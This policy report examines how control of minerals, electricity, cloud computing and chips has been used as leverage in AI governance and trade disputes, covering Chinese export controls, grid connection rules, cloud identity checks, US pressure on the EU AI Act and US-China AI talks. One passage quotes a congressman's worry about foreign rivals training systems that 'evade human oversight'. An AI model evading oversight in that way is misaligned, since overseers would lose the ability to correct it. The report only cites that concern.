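On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce published its broadest export controls, most of them due to take effect that November or December. They restricted five more rare earths and, for the first time, covered goods that never passed through China. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain materials, such as magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A Japanese magnet worth $1,000 would need a licence if it contained $1 of Chinese dysprosium. The ministry copied the method of the American foreign direct product rule.

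It also set different review standards for different uses. The ministry would in principle refuse foreign military users. It would decide case by case on applications for making processors of the 14-nanometre generation or newer, advanced memory chips, or the equipment that makes either, and on applications for artificial intelligence research with potential military uses. These rules covered TSMC, the Korean memory makers and ASML, along with many AI laboratories.

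The clause on AI is the closest any mineral control has come to setting a condition on how someone builds AI, but the condition concerned security. The ministry wanted to know whether the technology might serve a foreign army. It did not define "potential military uses", a phrase that could cover almost any capable general-purpose model. It also named no test or safeguard that would help an applicant qualify, and laboratories would have filled in the same form whatever their safety practices.

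### Minerals for export-control relief

President Trump responded on 10 October by threatening an extra 100% tariff and controls on critical software. On 30 October he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and each side paused its newest measures for a year. China suspended the October rules and, soon afterwards, the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, though sales to American military users remained banned. Washington suspended the affiliates rule, its port fees on Chinese ships and part of its tariffs.

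American officials had long insisted that export controls were a matter of national security and not open to trade negotiation. The suspension of the affiliates rule, following the deal over chip-design software, is strong evidence that minerals gave China leverage over those controls. But Washington gave up only a month-old rule and kept its main controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, while China kept the April licences on seven rare earths. Apart from lower tariffs, both sides ended up roughly where they had stood in September. The affiliates rule concerned which Chinese companies could buy American goods, so the bargain did not require either side to change its AI safety practices.

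China's leverage will weaken if other countries build their own supply. After China held back rare earths from Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan financed an Australian producer, Lynas, and cut the Chinese share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. A new magnet factory will still take several years to reach full output.

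### Where the truce stands

The one-year suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. The day before, China extended it to 10 January 2027 as part of a broader pause in tariffs and countermeasures while the two governments negotiate a longer deal (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The separate suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony now runs to 27 January (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). Exporters still need case-by-case licences for the seven rare earths China listed in April 2025 (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

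Trump and Xi did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day BIS published its rule on Chinese firms that rent chips abroad. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. At earlier meetings they had agreed to communicate better about AI risks, but neither government has made the supply of minerals depend on that agreement.

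Two-month extensions suit a government that wants to renew its threat regularly. They also put the next deadline close to the American defence bill. In July, Beijing condemned the plan to attach the MATCH Act and two other chip measures to the bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). If the bill becomes law in December, China will have a new grievance just before it decides whether to extend the suspension. If the suspension lapses, the October 2025 rules will take effect, including the review of AI research with military potential.

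## Electricity and cloud computing

Electricity, unlike gallium, gives one state little leverage over another. But a government can refuse a grid connection to anyone who wants to build a data centre on its territory, and some governments have set conditions for granting one.

### Why a grid connection is a local chokepoint

In most places one company runs the high-voltage network, and nobody could build a second network. A developer that wants to connect a large data centre applies to that company, which studies whether the nearby lines and power stations can handle the extra load. The company then makes an offer or puts the developer in a queue. An energy regulator writes the rules for these offers, so it can add a term that the grid company must apply to every new applicant.

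A developer can choose another country before it builds, since a data centre that trains models does not need to be near its users. Once it has spent billions on a site, its only real alternative to the grid is to generate its own power, and gas turbine manufacturers have years-long backlogs. In the bargaining model, L, the loss from a cut-off, is therefore small when the developer applies for a connection and very large a few years later. A regulator that demands too much at the application stage will lose the applicant, but the terms it writes into the connection contract will still bind when the developer can no longer leave.

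### Ireland

Data centres' share of Ireland's electricity use rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023, and they accounted for 85% of the growth in demand, according to the energy regulator CRU's *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025). In November 2021 CRU told the grid companies to offer a data centre a connection only if that suited the needs of the electricity system. CRU said it did not want a moratorium, but the criteria were so strict that they amounted to one, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long-Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*.

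On 12 December 2025 the regulator replaced this near-refusal with terms that an applicant could meet. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists the criteria for data centres that want more than 10 megavolt-amperes, or about 10 megawatts, which would run roughly 7,000 H100s on the figures given earlier:

- The developer must provide new power plants, on the site or nearby, that can run on demand.
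- It must add new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of the data centre's yearly consumption.
- The grid companies must consider whether the location is short of capacity.

The renewable requirement is expensive to meet. A data centre that drew a steady 50 megawatts would use 438 gigawatt-hours a year, so its owner would need about 350 gigawatt-hours of new renewable supply. Producing that much would take about 130 megawatts of onshore wind turbines running at an average of 30% of full output. The Irish Times reported in *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) that the new plants must also supply homes and businesses.

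The regulator was trying to balance secure supply, the limits of the grid and national carbon targets, as Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) explains. The policy covers only data centres, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025), so the regulator could have set terms on what they compute, but it did not.

### Texas

Customers waiting to connect to the main Texas grid in October 2025 wanted a total of 205 gigawatts, up from 56 gigawatts a year earlier, and data centres made up 70% of the 2025 total (Brown, Gerbas and Irvin, 2025, *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas*). The grid had never supplied more than about 86 gigawatts at once.

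Texas had passed Senate Bill 6 that June. It covers sites that need 75 megawatts or more, enough for about 54,000 H100s. Before connecting, their owners must make upfront financial commitments, show that they control the land and disclose any backup generators, according to Pillsbury. They must also pay for studies of the connection and a share of its cost. If the grid runs so short that its operator, ERCOT, must cut customers off, the large sites must accept cuts too, Utility Dive reported. A separate voluntary programme lets utilities ask them to reduce demand earlier or switch to their own generators.

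Texas law also requires a data centre built next to an existing power plant to install what Pillsbury calls a "kill switch", which lets the grid operator, ERCOT, isolate the site in an emergency. Advocates of AI safety have long wanted outsiders to be able to shut down a data centre, but ERCOT can use this switch only to protect the grid. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the state wanted to attract business, keep the grid reliable and avoid paying for power lines that nobody ends up using. The law sets the same terms for a cryptocurrency mine as for an AI laboratory of the same size.

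Many developers apply in several places for one project, so the length of the queue does not show that they accept these terms. The fees and disclosures are partly meant to identify applicants who will never build.

### Terms that come closer to the AI

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with a competition for a small amount of capacity. Bidders had to use no more than 0.3 watts on cooling and other overheads for each watt that reached the computers, and officials also considered what each project would bring to the economy. Four winners shared about 80 megawatts. Officials could score bids on safety testing as well, though the published criteria don't include it.

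Press reports in November 2025 described subsidies in the Chinese provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia that cut power bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips, while those using foreign chips got nothing. This condition is commercial and helps Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. China can offer these subsidies because it has spare power. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, by Anthropic's head of national security (Chhabra, 2025), reports that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added.

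None of the four schemes covers how anyone trains, tests or safeguards a model. A grid company can measure a site's power draw by the second, but those readings don't show whether the customer has tested a model for dangerous abilities. Energy regulators lack the staff, and usually the legal mandate, to find out. A government that wanted to add a safety condition would need another agency to certify the applicant first.

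### What Gulf states ask for their energy

The Gulf states have cheap gas, plentiful sunlight, open land and governments that can approve a power plant quickly, while an American developer may wait years for a grid connection. They have mainly asked for chips in return. According to press reports in May 2025, the preliminary American deal with the United Arab Emirates would allow it 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. The Emirates also wanted a stake in the AI developers, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

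Gulf governments have competed for data centre tenants by imposing fewer requirements on them. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law under which foreign governments and companies could keep data in Saudi data centres under their own countries' laws. No Gulf government appears to have asked a tenant to test its models or report accidents.

Their bargaining position partly explains this. The Gulf states need American chips, but a developer can find power in Texas or Norway, so a host that added safety inspections to its terms would risk losing the project.

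### Why a cloud provider can see and stop a customer

Nvidia has software that can indicate which country some of its newest chips are in, but the software cannot disable them, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes. A cloud provider can cut a customer off because it keeps possession of the chips. The customer sends its programs and data to the provider's machines, and the provider meters every hour of use for billing.

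The meter reveals a lot about size. Suppose a customer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold, on rented H100s running at a third of their top speed:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 84 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $170 million, a bill no provider would overlook. In the bargaining model, the provider's chance of detection, q, is therefore high for the amount of computing used, and L stays high for as long as the customer is training. But the bill does not show whether the customer tested the AI model afterwards, so q for a safety condition is still low unless someone also examines the AI model.

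Customers can also hide the size of a job by renting from several providers under different names. Members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that if a customer could split a job across ten clusters, the reporting threshold would have to be ten times lower. Providers would then have to log and compare the activity of many ordinary researchers and companies. Chinese customers have already used intermediaries to hide their identities.

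### The plan for identity checks

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, much as banks do. The rule would have required them to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, identify each customer's real owners, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer was going to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

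The second duty came close to being a safety measure because it depended on what a model might be able to do. But the provider would only have had to pass on information, and the customer could have kept its account without testing anything.

The department never finished the rule. The identity checks were based on an order from President Trump's first term, but the reports on AI training were based on the Biden order that Trump revoked in January 2025. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology still found no dedicated set of controls for cloud services. That June a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would require much less of providers than the 2024 plan would have.

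### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed a more ambitious bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). It would let BIS require licences when foreigners use controlled American technology over a network, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. BIS would decide which chips and countries to cover and set the licence terms.

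The authority could be broad enough to support a safety condition. In the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, listed foreign rivals training "systems that evade human oversight" among his worries, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). That is a central fear of AI safety researchers. But his examples are not in the bill's text, and he was arguing for keeping Russia, Iran, North Korea and China away from the chips. Nobody in the debate suggested giving access to customers that could show their systems stayed under human control.

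Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a matching bill in December 2025. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the idea but argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the Senate had not voted by the end of July 2026 and that supporters could still try to add the bill to the annual defence bill. The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese firms works through shipments of chips, so the Act would probably still matter for chips that never leave the United States.

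### Terms that companies set themselves

Microsoft's terms of service forbid using its cloud for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence of its products being used to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it reviewed its business records, without opening the unit's files, and found support for parts of the report, including that the unit used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. On 25 September it switched off those services for the unit.

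The case confirms that a provider can withdraw service from a state's military over how it uses computing power. It also shows the risk of relying on providers to notice misuse, since Microsoft had the billing records all along but acted only after journalists told it what to look for. The unit reportedly moved the recordings out soon after the article appeared and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, so Microsoft's condition probably did more to change the unit's supplier than to limit its surveillance.

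Anthropic restricts customers by location and ownership. It already barred use of its models from China and other restricted regions, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by owners based in those regions. Chhabra told the Senate that no other leading developer had done this. Anthropic later said that cutting off such firms had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore cannot regain access by showing that it uses the models responsibly, so the rule denies access on security grounds. Anthropic has also lobbied for tighter chip controls on China, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

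### Checking a customer's safety practice

No government appears to have required a cloud provider to check whether its customers test their models or build safeguards into them. California came closest with Senate Bill 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a very large model, ask whether the customer intended to do so, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. Developers would have owed the state separate safety duties, but cluster operators would not have had to check that developers met them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

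Since September 2025, China has required app stores to ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and to check how they label that content. The rule covers only labeling, but it shows that a government can make a middleman's service depend on a check of the customer's AI.

A cloud company would have trouble doing the same for dangerous abilities, partly because it is rarely neutral. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers, own shares in some of them and build competing models. Amazon did test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, though no rule required it to, and reported to the administration before the June 2026 order. If the law required such checks, a provider could use them to delay a competitor, or go easy on a customer it profits from as a supplier and shareholder.

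## Leverage used against AI safety rules

On 25 August 2025 President Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to countries whose technology laws he disliked. He wrote on his social network that digital taxes, digital services laws and digital markets regulations all harm or discriminate against American technology (Butler 2025, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*). Countries that kept such measures would face higher tariffs and export restrictions on "our Highly Protected Technology and Chips" (Washington Examiner, *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*).

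Trump's list did not include AI safety laws. Digital taxes take a share of large online companies' local revenue. The other two phrases fit the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms deal with illegal content, and its Digital Markets Act, which stops dominant platforms from favouring their own services. But Trump also warned countries about "Legislation, Rules, or Regulations" in general, so a government with an AI law could not be sure he meant to exempt it.

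A European Commission spokesperson, Paula Pinho, answered the next day that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate its own economy, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025). Trump does not appear to have carried out the chip part of the threat. BIS has since published several chip rules, but it justified them by the risk of diversion to China or military users, not by foreign taxes or digital laws.

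### Forty billion dollars of chips

Four days before the threat, the United States and the EU had published a trade framework that was friendlier on chips. According to the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the EU intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. At $30,000 each, the price implied by the later H200 terms, that would be about 1.3 million chips. The EU also plans to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". Washington will "endeavour to facilitate" the exports once those requirements are in place.

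This is a written security condition, but the framework is non-binding, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes. The South China Morning Post interprets "destinations of concern" as a reference to China. A European laboratory could meet the terms without testing any models.

The 19 points do not mention the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, though Washington may have asked for changes to it. They do cover other European laws. Besides promising flexibility on its carbon border charge, the EU agreed to address American complaints about its rules on deforestation and on companies' responsibility for their suppliers. It also confirmed that it would not make online companies pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic.

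### Trade threats over European digital law

Washington has since relied mainly on tariff threats. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and impose tariffs or other restrictions in response. The penalty need not fall on the industry in dispute (TrendForce, *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU*, 2026), so a dispute about search engines can lead to tariffs on machinery.

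Trump threatened a Section 301 case in September 2025 after the European Commission fined Google $3.5 billion (Fortnam, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*, 2025). In December the USTR named European companies that could face fees or restrictions, including DHL, SAP and the French AI developer Mistral (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). US officials also said they would not lower steel and aluminium tariffs unless the EU eased some of its rules. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, replied that Europeans had adopted those rules democratically and would protect them (Bloomberg Government, *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules*, 2025).

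One measure did take effect that same month, when the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped write much of the EU's digital law. The department accused them of pressing American platforms to censor speech, so the complaint was about content rules.

In July 2026 the Commission fined Google again, this time under the Digital Markets Act. In *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (USTR, 2026), US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained that the EU was targeting the most competitive American companies and that its actions on Android and search amounted to forced technology transfer. He did not mention the AI Act. Trump announced a Section 301 investigation the next day, but by 27 July the USTR had published no notice opening one. The tariffs that the USTR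 (2026) proposed on 25 November came from separate investigations into excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies. The proposed 15% on European goods (Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026) equals the ceiling in the August 2025 framework, so it is probably not an extra penalty for the Google fine.

The pressure has done little to change the laws. The EU has begun talking to Washington about the Digital Markets Act, and Greer said in April 2026 that this was a first, according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). Šefčovič has discussed a new forum on digital legislation, but he told Corlin that the EU cannot wipe out its rules, and the July fine shows that the Commission was still enforcing them. Europe has a little leverage of its own. The European Parliament attached terms to the trade deal that let the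 EU suspend it if Washington has not carried out its side by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe.

### Why the EU delayed parts of its AI Act

The AI Act is the only safety law that American pressure may have weakened. It has two main sets of safety duties. Companies that supply "high-risk" systems, used for purposes such as sorting job applicants, marking exams or deciding on loans, must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, they must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

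In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, three months after the trade framework and the chip threat.

| Date | In Europe | From Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | |
| February 2025 | The Act's first bans apply | Vice President Vance attacks heavy AI regulation at a summit in Paris |
| April 2025 | | Officials object to the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose models |
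| June and July 2025 | Sweden's prime minister asks for a pause, and more than 40 companies ask for two years; the Commission refuses | |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply on schedule | The trade framework, then the chip threat |
| November 2025 | France and Germany ask for a 12-month delay to the high-risk duties; the Commission proposes a delay the next day | Commerce Secretary Lutnick links lower steel tariffs to looser digital rules |
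| July 2026 | The delay becomes law | Trump announces a trade investigation over the Google fine |

Vance argued in Paris that excessive regulation could kill AI just as it was taking off, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Brussels had been discussing adjustments to the AI Act with the Trump administration. So Commission officials knew that Washington wanted a looser AI Act.

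But Europeans were asking for a delay before the chip threat and had their own reasons. The companies that wrote in July 2025, including Airbus, Mistral and ASML, complained of unclear and overlapping rules. The technical standards that explain how to comply were also late. Danish Standards, which helps write them, says the postponement was partly meant to let standards and guidelines be finished first. The Commission's original proposal fits that account, because it would have started the high-risk duties a set period after the standards became available, and no later than a fixed date. CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules* also reports broad acceptance in Brussels that regulation is not helping innovation.

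The Commission's choice of what to delay is better evidence of its motives than the timing. Most companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations are American, and American officials had objected to the code of practice for such models. If the Commission had been trying to satisfy Washington, it would have delayed the rules for those models first. Instead it postponed the high-risk duties, which fall on thousands of European companies, and did not change the timetable for the largest models.

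The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), six days before the high-risk duties would have applied. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those built into products such as machinery have until 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. The amendment also adds new bans and expands the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The office's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as planned.

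The delay would probably have happened without American pressure. That pressure may have made the delay easier to propose or extended it by a few months, but there is no public evidence that anyone offered or withheld chips to get it.

### Broadband money and state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that makes federal money for internet access conditional on US states' AI rules. The money is not a chokepoint, because nobody needs it to build AI, but the bargaining is the same as with chips.

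Trump's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would lose access to "non-deployment" funds from a $42 billion broadband programme, meaning money for purposes other than building networks, such as training people to use the internet. About $21 billion of the programme's money remained after the first round of proposals, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026), an average of $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories. Trump also told other agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.

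In this case, AI safety rules were much closer to being a direct target. The only state law Trump singled out was Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by AI systems, but he also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to "disclose or report information" in ways that violate the Constitution. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* counted both among the laws at risk. In February 2026, two Republican members of Congress asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to put the RAISE Act on the list, according to S&P Global. Trump wanted a future national law to leave alone state rules on child safety, data centres and governments' own use of AI, but he gave no such protection to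 rules against catastrophic accidents.

The administration has not carried out the broadband threat. The agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), missed its March deadline for saying which states would lose money (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In September it opened a new round of network building and left other uses of the funds to later guidance. At the end of that month, six senators from both parties were still pressing for that guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

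States have also had reason to doubt that the condition would survive in court. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a similar plan to tie broadband money to a pause on state AI laws. The Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to be clear and related to the purpose of the money. Trump seems to have anticipated the objection, since he told Commerce to explain how conflicting state AI laws threaten broadband networks.

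New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. By October 2026, Illinois had also enacted a law on the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Legislators have moved to narrower bills, but *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) attributes that to governors who had vetoed or derailed the broader ones. In the bargaining model, p was low because of the legal doubts, and L was a few hundred million dollars that states had not yet received.

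### Laws that governments never propose

A threat can also work before anyone writes a law. Suppose Norland's own experts think that mandatory safety tests would prevent $2.4 billion of harm and cost its companies $2 billion. The tests are worth having, by $0.4 billion. But if Norland could lose $10 billion by having its chips cut off, the risk outweighs the benefit once it puts the chance of a cut-off above

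0.4 ÷ 10 = 4%

To make an unwilling Norland adopt the same tests, Washington needed a more than 20% chance of carrying out its threat. Dropping a rule saves a country's companies money, so its government gives up less by abandoning safety tests than by accepting them under pressure, unless it thinks the tests would prevent something far worse. A vague threat on social media could therefore be enough to block a rule, though far too weak to impose one.

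No government has publicly dropped an AI safety rule to protect its chip supply, but evidence is thin because nobody records the bills that ministers decide not to introduce. Washington has tried to make other governments fear the consequences. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative warned that it would treat other countries that pursue an "EU-style strategy" as it treats the EU, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025).

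Britain is the closest example of an ally giving way to the United States on AI safety rules. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed an AI bill to stay in step with the new Trump administration, partly because they worried that regulation would put off AI companies. Chips were not the stated reason, and the government had other doubts about the bill. Canada gave way more clearly, but over its digital services tax. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax, and Canada dropped it two days later.

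South Korea is a counterexample. It passed its AI law in December 2024, and ten months later Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. The government did promise companies at least a year without fines once the law took effect, but South Korea's own industry had asked for more time.

### Threats spent on other goals

A supplier can also block safety measures unintentionally by using its leverage for something else. Buyers will concede only so much to keep an input, and the United States has made many demands. In the August 2025 framework, the EU said it intended to buy $750 billion of American energy, expected its companies to invest $600 billion in the United States, planned to buy more American weapons and agreed to cut tariffs. If the United States had then asked for joint safety testing, the EU would have had less left to concede and less political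 room to concede it, because European leaders do not want voters to think they are bowing to Washington. China has used its leverage over minerals to loosen chip controls.

In September 2025 the United States and Britain signed a technology partnership that included work on testing standards by their government AI institutes. Washington suspended it that December, reportedly because of disagreements unrelated to AI, over Britain's digital tax and food standards. The institutes may well have kept working together, but the formal commitment on AI testing lapsed.

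Frequent threats also become less effective. Trump has followed through on some tariff threats and retreated from others, as Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* notes. Each threat he drops lowers p for later ones, including any that a future president might make to promote safety.

### Are such rules trade barriers?

The administration's case is strongest against the Digital Markets Act. The law applies to a short list of very large platforms, most of them American, and Greer says the EU's fines on Google alone exceed 2% of the EU budget. ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, argues for a Section 301 investigation if talks fail. A government could in principle write an AI safety law that also falls mostly on foreign companies, by setting the threshold just above the size of its own companies' models.

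In the December order, Trump argued against state AI laws on the grounds that fifty different sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for start-ups. He also argued that some laws may push developers to make models give false answers to avoid discrimination claims, and that some states in effect regulate companies outside their borders.

European officials reply that they apply the same rules to everyone. The Digital Markets Act has covered ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, since 2023, contrary to Trump's claim that the digital laws spare Chinese technology companies. The AI Act also covers the French company Mistral, which asked for a pause. The turtle rulings also weaken Washington's case, because they eventually upheld an American import condition. An AI rule that set a neutral threshold and treated domestic companies equally could reasonably claim the same protection.

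Conflicting state laws do impose costs, but for the largest models those costs are smaller than Trump suggests. The California, New York and Illinois laws all rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, so a developer can reuse much of its compliance work. Congress could replace them with one national law, as the order proposes. Until it does, a state that gives up its law to get the broadband money would have no federal safety law in its place.

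The administration accepts some safety requirements. Six months after the order, Commerce kept two Anthropic models offline until the company added a safeguard. Officials controlled that requirement and could withdraw it, whereas other governments had written and published the laws officials opposed, so companies could read them in advance.

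## Chips and AI safety in talks between the United States and China

The United States has let China buy AI chips in return for a share of the revenue and, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, as part of a deal over magnets. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, argues that such deals are displacing American policy on technology competition. Washington has never publicly offered China chips in return for safer AI, although several writers have proposed some version of that trade and the two governments have discussed AI risks since 2024.

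### The 2024 talks

Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks on AI. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House (now Anthropic's head of national security) and Seth Center of the State Department, to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer 2026, Carnegie Endowment), China sent foreign-policy officials who wanted Washington to lift its chip controls. The discussion drifted into politics and trade.

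Singer adds that "chips for safety", meaning looser chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, was rejected that year. The American side presumably rejected the idea, since it controlled the chips China was asking for. No public account describes what safety measures China would have offered.

That November, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out that neither country's policy depended on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and where to make the announcement. About two weeks later, the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

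### Three summits in 2026

President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart government talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year of farm goods and China's promise to address shortages of rare earths, but doesn't mention AI or chips. Chip controls were "notably absent" from the discussions, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). The news site AlterNet reported in *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* that the Commerce Department had just approved Nvidia sales to Chinese companies. Neither government presented that approval as a concession in exchange for the AI talks.

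American officials then hoped for a dedicated round of AI talks before Xi visited Washington in September. They wanted a joint working group whose members had technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. Instead, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng fitted AI into a trade meeting, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026).

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that at the September summit the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Other results included Chinese purchases of American coal and lower tariffs on $30 billion of "non-sensitive goods" in each direction, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The tariff deal almost certainly excludes advanced chips, because they are among the most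 sensitive goods.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy because Trump had taken a "very firm line".

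| Meeting | Result on AI | American chip policy around the meeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, May 2024 | No agreement | China asked for relief and got none |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear weapons | New limits on memory two weeks later |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Government talks on AI to resume | No chip terms announced |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | No chip terms announced |
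| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military action | H200 limit unchanged, and a new rule on rented chips that week |

The United States controlled the chips in every case, but neither government has publicly made access to them depend on an AI commitment. The two leaders could have reached a private understanding, but if they did, China got very little for it, because Washington tightened the rules on rented chips in the same week as the military agreement.

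China also had little reason to ask for something in return. A communication channel requires almost nothing of either side and protects both. Xi had already said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, so the military understanding committed him to a principle that China publicly supported. Neither government has announced how it would check what the other's armed forces do. In the bargaining model, C, the cost of agreeing, was small enough that the United States didn't need leverage.

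### How much China still needs American chips

Any proposal to trade chips for a larger concession from China depends on how badly China wants the chips. In 2024 its negotiators asked for relief from the controls. By May 2026, MLex reported, Beijing felt less urgency because it was speeding up its push for self-sufficiency.

Weak sales seem to confirm this. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 while China tried to build its own supply. The weaker H20 had sold poorly too. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) went further, saying that China didn't want the chips Trump was offering.

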